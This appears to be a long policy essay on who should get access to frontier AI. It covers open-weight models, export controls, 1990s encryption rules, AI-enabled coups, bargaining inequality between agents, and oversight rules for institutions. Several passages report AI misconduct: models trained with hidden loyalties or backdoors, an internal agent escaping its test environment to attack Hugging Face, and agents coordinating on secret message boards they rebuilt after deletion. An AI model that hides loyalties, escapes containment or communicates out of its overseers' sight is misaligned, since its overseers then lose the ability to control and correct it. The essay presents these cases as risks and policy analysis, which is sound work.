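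Alibaba is a more doubtful example. Bloomberg reported in November that the company had launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. But according to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba already offered an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, only through hosted access in September 2025. It was keeping its best models closed before Mythos existed, and selling access is reason enough to do that.

The Chinese government has started to tighten its own control over AI exports. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Kimi K3 has more than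 2 trillion parameters.

The draft has large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes hosted access and anything already public, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the government was still taking comments on the draft. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

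If China did stop open-weight releases, individuals everywhere would lose their main source of strong downloadable models. Ergo would become the best model available for download, and by Raschka's measure the lag would double from about three months to six. American policy on limits would then depend heavily on a decision Beijing made mainly to protect Chinese interests.

### What American rules can still reach

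The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August covers closed models before release. Axios reported that the text rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. The White House has not published its reasons, but outsiders have suggested several. One is that Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate with a voluntary framework. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared domination of AI by a few closed American companies more than Chinese competition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have also signed a letter against broad limits on open models, according to another essay in Lawfare.

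As a result, officials review models that the developer could still withdraw but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open-weight models would be a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce the risks. Because an open-weight release is irreversible, officials would have to review the model beforehand. They could do this with Amazon's models, but they could not make Moonshot wait for a review.

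Export controls don't solve this either. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The government has four plausible places to act:

- **Chips.** American controls on advanced chips have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, AsiaOne reports, though Chinese companies are finding ways round them. This lengthens the lag for every ability at once.
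- **Access to closed models.** If developers and officials can identify the accounts that a rival uses for distillation, they can cut them off.
- **Unpublished weights.** The government has a fairly good legal claim to stop an American developer from sending these abroad.
- **Hosting companies.** The Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

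Rules for hosts would affect attackers who rent, which matters while the best models need dozens of graphics cards. They would do nothing about someone who already has a copy and the hardware to run it, and they might leave law-abiding American firms without a cheap model that criminals go on using. Export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home, as another essay in Just Security points out, because an American can attack an American hospital without exporting anything.

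### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from spreading. For most of the 1990s, it treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but companies needed a licence to export it, and they usually got one for ordinary commercial software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to the rest of the world.

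A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, so the controls had given foreign customers a product that a determined student could break. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

Those customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, including at least 167 with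 strong encryption. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls and let companies export retail products of any strength to most countries after a review.

The weak versions were still causing problems in 2015, when researchers discovered that many websites accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick common browsers into using them. This exposed some Americans too, although the controls were never meant to weaken their encryption. A government that orders a worse version for one group can't be sure that only that group will be affected.

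The comparison with PGP fails because frontier models are much harder to produce. One programmer could write PGP, and mathematicians in dozens of countries could write something as good. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of money, and the leading open-weight models come from two countries. Those two governments could therefore slow the arrival of new models for everyone, which 35 governments could not have done for encryption software. But once a developer has published a model's weights, they spread about as easily as PGP did.

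Delay is also easier to justify for AI that writes exploits than it was for encryption. Encryption mostly protects the person using it, so holding it back left people exposed. Holding back an exploit-writing model for six months can give defenders time to fix their software.

### Stronger AI for the state

Military and intelligence rivalry does not lead states to release models to the public. An intelligence agency that has found a secret flaw in a rival's software wants to know whether a new model can find it too, and to use the flaw before somebody repairs it. Leicht therefore expects new models to go first to the American security agencies, which may delay their wider release, then to trusted defenders, and only later to everyone else. In China, worry about Mythos has prompted companies to try to build their own versions. The October draft would also ban the export of AI agents designed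 for national defence.

Computing power for frontier models is also scarce, so an agency or a large company that buys more of it can leave less for subscribers. Leicht thinks efficiency gains don't fully solve this problem, because they make last year's model cheap while the newest one keeps getting more expensive.

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. If they agree on limits, a ban on publishing dangerous weights will be easier to enforce than limits on the states themselves, because everyone can see when a developer breaks the ban, but neither state can easily see what the other's intelligence service is running in its own data centre. Any agreement will therefore most likely limit what the public can download and leave both states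 free to keep building for themselves.

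## What are the dangers of leaving the strongest AI to states and companies?

The most serious danger is that a few people in a government or an AI company could seize or keep power without needing many others to cooperate. A more everyday danger is that people with weak AI will get worse deals from organisations with strong AI. Giving individuals weaker AI adds to both dangers but isn't the main cause of either. Even if everybody used the same model, armies and large companies would have far more computing power, money and data.

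### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, so enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree. Martial law lasted about six hours.

Officials can refuse too. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. A third official fired the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned the following year. Workers have a similar power. In 1980 strikes in Polish shipyards forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union.

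A ruler with AI that can do these jobs no longer needs the cooperation of the people who did them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a leader could use this to seize power even in an established democracy. A government first replaces some of its staff with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed. Someone then has to decide whose orders the AI follows when orders conflict, and the head of state may insist that it follow theirs, even when they are illegal. Once the army has enough obedient machines to hold the capital, the leader can ignore the remaining soldiers. That might not take many machines, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

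Plotters could also keep a coup secret more easily if machines replaced most of the participants. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that nobody does is less than 1% with 500 participants and about 95% with five.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two checks that keep a government responsive to its people. The government can't antagonise its soldiers and police too much, or harm the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. The public can also revolt as a last resort. AI could weaken both checks. Machines that replaced soldiers and police would have no relatives among the protesters, and a state with good enough surveillance might break up a protest movement before it became large.

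Not every concentration of power ends this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. The argument about soldiers and officials includes such an explanation. A court can rule that a president has broken the law, but people have to enforce the ruling, and a president with obedient machines may be able to stop them. The argument is still a forecast, since no army can yet do without people.

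### Secret loyalties and private head starts

An AI company could also take power from a government. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company leader who trains models to be secretly loyal to him or her. The models pass the army's security tests, the army installs them in its weapons, and later they obey the leader instead of the generals. If AI does most of the work of building the next model, it could give that model the same secret loyalty.

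Researchers have already built a simple hidden behaviour into AI models. In a 2024 experiment, a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody has found a secretly loyal model in real use. A company leader who wanted to build one would also have to hide the work from colleagues. That gets easier as fewer people are involved, and in OpenAI's research organisation AI agents already do about three days of work for each day of human work.

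A small group might not need hidden loyalties if it had a model that nobody else could use. With that model, the group could plan, persuade, break into networks and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies' internal systems may give them abilities we associate with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks. A company could gain such power unintentionally if a government came to depend on its AI for critical operations. In early 2026 the American government was able to order its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because it had other suppliers. It would have less choice if one company were far ahead of the others.

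*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose two rivals each double in size in eight years, then four, then two, then one, and one rival is a year ahead. The leader starts out about 7% larger. It is 14% larger after eight years, 33% after twelve, and twice as large after fourteen. With steady growth, the lead would have stayed at 7%. Growth can't speed up forever, so the leader would have to turn this advantage into something lasting, such as control of unclaimed resources. So far, the leads that outsiders can measure have lasted only months.

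Power can also shift without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a scenario in which elected officials still sign the decisions, but AI infrastructure determines which options they can choose from. A minister who gets three plans for a crisis from the same system still has a choice, but only among those plans, and whoever runs the system decides what the minister never sees. A stronger personal AI would help only if the minister, or somebody outside the government, could also get the data that went into the plans.

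### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

The idea that technology can favour either rulers or the public predates AI. In his October 1945 newspaper essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell suggested that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He credited the musket, which people could make almost anywhere, with helping the American and French revolutions succeed.

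Because the atomic bomb seemed to need an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, Orwell expected two or three huge states that couldn't conquer each other and whose subjects couldn't revolt. He thought a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, but might instead have "plunged us back into barbarism". Bostrom's thought experiment about a nuclear weapon made of glass and metal develops the possibility of barbarism.

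AI fits both of Orwell's categories. Training a frontier model is more like building a battleship, but anyone can copy the weights once they are public. The strongest current AI therefore favours states and large companies, while slightly older AI spreads more like rifles among people with the hardware to run it.

Orwell's rule that expensive weapons tend to favor despotism leaves out the people who operate them. In Leipzig in October 1989, tens of thousands of unarmed demonstrators marched against an East German government that had tanks, and the security forces held their fire. The government fell soon afterwards. Because a tank's crew can refuse orders, a tank that needed no crew would fit Orwell's rule much better than the tanks he knew.

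### Howard's warning about two levels of access

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, raised a similar worry about proposals to license AI models. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A rule that demands safe models would therefore lead companies to keep the full model for themselves and sell everyone else a restricted service. People with the full model would have far more power than those with the service.

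Howard argued that some ambitious people would spend about $100 million to train their own model, and others would use bribery, blackmail or theft to get one. The rest would try to lead the companies that had full models or the government departments that decided who could have them. A licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Insiders could also use each model to build a better one, making it harder for anyone else to compete.

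Much of this has happened, including the split between Fable and Mythos, the reported break-in and the White House's role in choosing customers. But the gap is smaller than Howard feared, because the two models differ in only a few subjects and downloadable models are only months behind.

Howard also argued that governments should regulate how people use models and not how companies develop them, because a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 weakens this argument. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the attack came from an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test. If testing counts as use, rules about use would also have to cover what companies do with unreleased models, which is much of what Howard wanted to leave unregulated.

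### Agentic inequality

The economic danger doesn't require anyone to seize power. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, use that term for differences in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise because people have unequal access to AI agents, or agents of unequal ability. They distinguish three dimensions:

- **Availability:** whether someone has a working agent at all.
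- **Quality:** how intelligent, fast and reliable the agent is, which tools and data it can use, and how it tends to behave.
- **Quantity:** how many agents someone can run at once.

Differences in the number of AI agents, their quality and the records they can search compound. Suppose a tenant with one agent and a few photographs is arguing with a large property company about a deposit. The company has hundreds of better agents that can search the records of every similar dispute. Even people with identical agents get different results, because some are better at using them or have better equipment.

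Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technology because they act in a person's place and deal directly with other people's agents. A spreadsheet helps a shopper compare prices, but an agent can also negotiate with the shop's agent. An agent that compares every offer and spots misleading sales tactics might benefit shoppers by putting real pressure on companies. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) predicts that agents will do a great deal to reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

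### What happens when unequal agents bargain

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales between an AI buyer and an AI seller. The products were real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and was told to get the biggest discount it could. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

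The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared deals in which both sides used it with deals in which one side had a weaker model:

| Weaker model | When it bought, it paid | When it sold, it received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.09% more | 14.13% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.09% more | 7.62% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.10% more | 6.94% less |

A buyer who loses 2% on a $20,000 car loses about $400, which is annoying but not ruinous. Sellers lost far more, 9.5% on average. Most people buy goods from companies but also sell their work to companies, so a freelancer's agent might matter more than a shopper's, though the experiment didn't test wages.

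Weak agents also made mistakes that a sensible person would avoid. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail.

All these models are old, and the goods never changed hands. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The participants exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

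For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are considerable, since the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

People barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. If customers can't tell that their agent is costing them money, competition is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

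A stronger agent doesn't always get its owner a better deal. In a simulation of companies buying from suppliers, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 let the seller keep more of the gains than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did. When the product's retail price was high, buyers made more profit with the weaker model. How an agent tends to bargain can therefore matter as much as its intelligence. A large company can train or test its agents until they bargain the way it wants, while most consumers will have to use whatever agents are on the market.

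Anthropic sold both of the models used in Project Deal to the public, so no safety restriction caused the losses there. The better model cost more to run. Limiting a model's help with hacking or virology would hardly change how it negotiates over a bike. But a rule that gave the public a weaker model for every task could make such losses common.

### When computing power is scarce

Cost can create an access gap even if no rule restricts who can use a model. A word processor's maker wants as many customers as possible because each extra copy costs almost nothing to sell. But each answer from a frontier model uses expensive chips that can't serve another customer at the same time. Leicht argued in May that frontier access would therefore become scarce even without security restrictions. Developers had repeatedly run short of computing power and reduced what they offered, and Anthropic was looking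 for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including those of its rival xAI.

When there isn't enough computing power for everyone, developers can raise prices, limit usage or choose their customers. Leicht expects firms with security clearance to get open-ended access, while most people can use the best models only through a chat window or a coding tool with built-in limits. American companies might also get first access to American computing power, leaving businesses elsewhere to wait. Leicht thinks this future would be bad, and wants more data centres partly to avoid it.

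Only some of this had happened by December. Individuals in many countries can subscribe to Fable 5.2, but few could afford to use AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher, who uses more than $600 worth a day. At that rate, a monthly budget of $200 would last a third of a working day. A subscription can buy more use than that because developers subsidise consumer plans, but they can reduce the subsidy whenever chips are scarce.

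The difference matters most for work that gets better with more computing. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme used about $100,000 of computing, more than a typical American household earns in a year. Even with full access to Mythos Preview, a private person probably couldn't have paid for that much.

### Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone superintelligence

In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the most prominent case against restricting individuals to weaker AI. His essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. He argues that the way to make it safe is to give it to everybody, because people with competing interests naturally keep each other in check.

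Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would decide cases more fairly than they do now, because today's litigants often have lawyers of very unequal skill. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair every system. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous situation is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

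In the essay, Zuckerberg says that the police and the military should have more computing power than the people they guard against, and sometimes better models. He also wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can start repairing critical systems before the public release. But he objects to delaying that release. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks that others raise.

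### Law, software and disease

The argument works well for lawyers. A judge hears both sides, so better arguments on both sides should usually help whoever is right. Giving a tenant a strong legal AI also doesn't endanger third parties. Even here, the two sides have different amounts at stake. A tenant won't pay more than $1,500 to recover a $1,500 deposit. A company that uses the same clause in 10,000 leases has $15 million at stake, so it can sensibly use far more computing power on the same case.

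Zuckerberg is probably right about software in the long run, once most code has had its flaws removed. Open-source software has benefited from many people looking for its flaws. But volunteers still have thousands of flaws to fix from Anthropic's reports alone, and if everyone had an exploit-writing AI today, attackers could use those flaws immediately.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes this objection in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Experts spent careers working out how to keep the balance between two nuclear superpowers stable, and Zuckerberg's balance would have 8.3 billion participants. Even if a stable balance is possible, Wroe expects a period of "cyber and other security carnage" first. Zuckerberg partly accepts the problem, since his plan to give the government early versions of models assumes that defenders need a head start. The disagreement is about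 how long the head start should be and whether the public should wait.

Pathogens are the hardest case for distributing strong AI widely. A personal AI could tell someone to stay at home and wear a mask, but it couldn't make them immune. Tech Policy Press' *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals* argues more generally that pandemics and inequality call for collective action, which more powerful personal assistants can't replace.

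Zuckerberg treats biology differently from hacking. He notes that people have been able to make harmful substances for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants companies to keep reducing the risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. If harmful examples start to appear, he would adjust the strategy. That plan is reasonable for dangers that begin small, but, as Platformer objects, it doesn't address a harm that society can't learn from gradually, such as an engineered pandemic.

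Wroe thinks an argument that needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for other uses. This seems too harsh. Defenders can repair software remotely, but not people, so it makes sense to treat the two differently. But the exception does mean that Zuckerberg's argument can't support giving everyone a model with no restrictions.

### Is access the same as power?

Someone who uses a company's agent doesn't control it. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt argue that Meta could make its users more capable while making itself more powerful. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries in similar terms. United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt say that fast, poorly moderated growth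 can let harm spread, though they don't claim that subsidised access caused the violence there.

A host can also change the agent, raise its price or switch it off, as Fable's subscribers learned in June. The host may also see everything users tell the agent. Axios reported that Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its assistant, though the company had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg promises that future agents will have a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see the user's information. Open-weight models avoid much of this problem. On the day the essay came out, Meta released one called Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. Meta can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

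People with equal models can also have unequal bargaining positions. In the simulation of companies and suppliers, delay hurt one side more than the other. When the product's retail price was high, a buyer who could wait got 75.5% of the gains from the deal. When the seller could wait and the buyer couldn't, the buyer got 37.4%. A person who needs money for this month's rent is in the weaker position, whichever model they use. Meta's plan to auction extra computing power would keep prices low when chips are plentiful, but favour whoever can pay the most when chips are scarce.

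Meta would gain a great deal if governments accepted the argument. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an employee of Meta's rival Anthropic, notes that the essay's policies closely match Meta's commercial interests. They include faster approval for data centres, fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation, which would let Meta learn from the models of competitors that are ahead of it. Meta's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to separate the case for wide access from the case for Meta. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future did this in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He agreed that open-source AI matters for defence, but said that only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's systems.

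Spreading power among people doesn't keep AI under control either. Zuckerberg hopes that many agents with different owners would check each other. But the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment coordinated on secret message boards, and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. Those agents came from one company. Agents from rival companies might cooperate less, but nobody has shown that they would reliably stop one another.

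Zuckerberg also admits that an AI that keeps improving itself could become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. He imagines one that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity. Such a system would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match the rest combined. His answer is to direct most computing power towards people's own goals, but in this example even 98% wouldn't be enough, because the system could outmatch it with the remaining 2%.

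### If everyone had the same model

Suppose Anthropic gave every subscriber Mythos 5.2 tomorrow, with no filters, and other companies did the same with their best models. Some of the dangers would shrink and others would hardly change:

| Danger | How much weaker personal AI adds to it | What remains if everyone has the same model |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI | Some, because journalists and protesters find it harder to expose and resist the leader | Most of it, because a citizen's AI can't refuse an order on a soldier's behalf |
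| A few insiders use a model that nobody else has | A lot, because outsiders can't match it or examine it | Differences in computing power |
| A company hides a secret loyalty in its models | Some, because fewer outsiders can look for it | The loyalty, now in everybody's copy |
| People lose money to stronger agents | A lot if the public's model is weaker at everything, little if it only lacks hacking and virology | Differences in money, patience and number of agents |
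| A company controls the AI that people depend on | Little | All of it, for hosted models |
| AI escapes human control | Nothing | All of it, with more copies running |

Equal access would help most against insiders with a private model, but much of that benefit doesn't require giving the model to a billion people. Rival companies, courts, a parliament's own experts and opposition parties could check the insiders if they had the same model and enough computing power to use it. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing strong systems among several independent parties for this reason. The people most likely to lose out would be those without an institution behind them, such as freelance reporters or the organisers of a new protest movement.

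Limits on a few subjects hardly affect most of what those people do. A reporter who wants to search leaked accounts, or an organiser who wants to plan a march, doesn't need help with viruses or exploits. A general limit on the public's AI would hinder all their work, while the government and the companies they were investigating kept the best models.

Limits on AI help with hacking do have some political downside, because governments hack journalists. A reporter who suspects that a state has put spyware on their phone needs an AI that can analyze malicious software. Fable may pass such a request to a weaker model. The reporter could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access, but would have to identify themselves to an American company and wait for its approval.

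## Which rules could limit misuse without giving institutions unchecked power?

Blocking a few dangerous abilities, with a fair way for individuals to qualify for more access, would probably prevent about as much misuse as giving the public weaker AI in general. But it wouldn't restrain the states and companies that keep the full model, so they need rules of their own. Many people also need help paying for the AI they are free to use. The tests for each rule are whether it reduces misuse by individuals and whether it keeps a check on institutions.

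Suppose a security researcher works alone on the controllers that run water pumps and has published a dozen flaws. They suspect a new one, but the manufacturer insists it is harmless. The researcher could find out by writing an exploit and testing it on a controller they have bought. A developer has a restricted model that could write the exploit, and a large defence contractor and an intelligence agency both use it, but the developer refuses the researcher access.

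The example is realistic. In June the American cyberdefence agency CISA had full access to Mythos Preview but still no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

### Fairer limits on individuals

On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full hacking ability. Anthropic's public models also block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

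A narrow block inconveniences some honest users, but reporters and campaigners who investigate governments can still use a strong model for most of their work. The narrow block therefore does better on the second test than the three-tier proposal.

A narrow block doesn't help the pump researcher, because it still blocks writing exploits. Under Anthropic's rules, the researcher could get only the lowest level of access, which doesn't cover that work. For the level that does, Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof from a testing firm, including a single recent credit in the firm's name for discovering a flaw listed in the public catalogue. A lone researcher can't apply for that level, even with a dozen such credits.

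They could register a one-person company and publish the next flaw they find under its name. That might work, though Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone with the right documents. The company would also have to confirm that it runs background checks, which would presumably cover only its owner.

The rules therefore partly test whether applicants have the right paperwork. A fairer rule would let individuals qualify by offering the same proof as firms and meeting equivalent security standards. The developer could also run the model in a locked online workspace connected only to software the researcher owns or has permission to test, which would make a stolen account less useful.

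Suppose 5,000 lone researchers qualified for access without filters, and each was a thousand times as likely as an ordinary user to attempt a disaster. At the illustrative rates used earlier (one user in ten million tries each year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds), they would add one attempt every two years and one disaster every 200 years. Attempts might succeed more often without filters, so the developer would still need to monitor what these researchers did.

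Anthropic's rules don't list journalists among the individuals who can apply. A reporter who examines spyware could perhaps apply as a researcher, and Anthropic could easily clarify this in its rules. Open-source maintainers can apply. In October Anthropic (2026) also began offering open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models, so maintainers can benefit without using the models directly.

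#### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Anthropic lets people it refuses apply again after seven days, but its rules don't describe an appeal. OpenAI tells individuals who fail verification for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, that support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

Companies make mistakes, so applicants need a way to challenge their decisions. OpenAI removed some individuals' access after a technical fault in its verification process, for which it apologised. It invited them to reapply but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told the news site TechCrunch they had lost access.

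Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended a transparent appeals process with a faster route for researchers. In August an article in Tech Policy Press argued that when the US government restricts a model, the developer should get a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority. It also proposed a maximum length for the review, with release by default when the time runs out.

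People a developer refuses could have similar rights. The developer would tell the pump researcher which requirement they had failed and what evidence would meet it, without revealing how it detects fraud. Someone who hadn't made the first decision would review the case within five days, and an outside panel would hear any further appeal within 30 days. If 10,000 people appealed each year and each case took three hours at $100 an hour, the process would cost $3 million. The restriction would lapse after a year unless whoever imposed it published a reason for renewing it. For pathogens, restrictions could renew by default, but whoever imposed them would still have to publish a reason.

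Even 30 days is a long time if the pump flaw is real and a criminal finds it first. Anthropic's reviews for the exploit-writing level already take longer than the two-week target because demand is high. Applicants can use a lower level while they wait, but this helps only if it covers their work. In an urgent case, the developer could run the test itself and tell the researcher and the manufacturer the result.

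#### Identity checks as surveillance

Trusted access also creates records that others could misuse, and this problem is harder to fix than slow appeals. Once a reporter investigating spyware has proved who they are, their requests may reveal much of their evidence. A government could demand those records, or a hacker could steal them.

A press association or a university could check the reporter's identity and give the developer only a code. The developer could still block the code if its holder broke the rules, but it wouldn't know the holder's name. The European Union's digital identity wallets similarly let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. But a court could order both organisations to hand over their records, and the reporter's requests to the AI might be enough to identify them. This is another reason to keep the list of restricted subjects short, so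 that fewer people have to show a passport.

### Rules for institutions

Treating the researcher more fairly would not reveal what the contractor or the intelligence agency does with the model. The agency might find the same pump flaw and keep it secret to use for spying. The United States has a process for deciding whether to tell manufacturers about such flaws, but officials weigh the choice among themselves. A researcher outside the government would report the flaw, so giving individuals access is a modest check on institutions.

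**Independent evaluation** can reveal dangers that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish. It also reduces misuse by individuals, because evaluators can find ways around a model's safeguards before attackers do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats evaluators' access separately from governments' access. This distinction is useful because government testers may know that a model is dangerous and be unable to tell the public. According to Tech Policy Press, the administration reportedly told its testing centre to stop publishing assessments within days of the June order.

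Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit. But many existing measures are voluntary. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the security company HackerOne published a framework in January to give outside AI researchers legal clarity. Companies don't have to adopt it. Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

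Voluntary checks can also disappear. Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, recalls that in 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on some of its policies and later ended the votes. A legal duty would last longer, but evaluators need skilled staff and computing power, and RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* warns that their access could expose a model to theft or manipulation.

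**Disclosure of internal models** has to come first, since nobody can ask to evaluate a model they don't know exists. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This puts little burden on developers, but the public doesn't automatically see the summaries.

**Logs** would record who used a model, for what purpose and under what legal authority. For example, a system logged the FBI's searches of a foreign intelligence database, so reviewers could check them afterwards. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including one on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The log didn't prevent the misuse, but the court might never have learned of it otherwise.

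Inspectors couldn't read every request an agency made, but a classifier could flag requests about judges, journalists or opposition politicians for a person to read. Similar classifiers already check individuals' requests. Logs of these requests would need strong protection, since a foreign spy who stole them would learn whom the agency was watching. A company's logs would need protection too, because they would contain trade secrets. Inspectors could reduce both risks by reading the logs at the agency or company instead of taking copies away.

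**Bans on named uses** give inspectors something definite to look for. A law could forbid agencies from using AI to track political opponents or interfere in elections. It could also forbid the army from installing AI that follows one leader's illegal orders, which would address part of the danger of an AI-enabled coup. The European Union's AI Act already bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, and Anthropic bans election interference at every level of access.

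A company may not be able to enforce its own ban against a government. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its contract with the American military, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The dispute led to the supply-chain measures. The government could also turn to other suppliers, whereas a law would bind every supplier.

**Giving courts, legislatures and opposition parties equal access to AI models** would let them check the executive's claims. With the same models, a parliament's experts could have tested in June whether Amazon's bypass was as dangerous as officials said. The British parliament has given opposition parties money for research and staff since 1975. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until it cut the office's funding in 1995.

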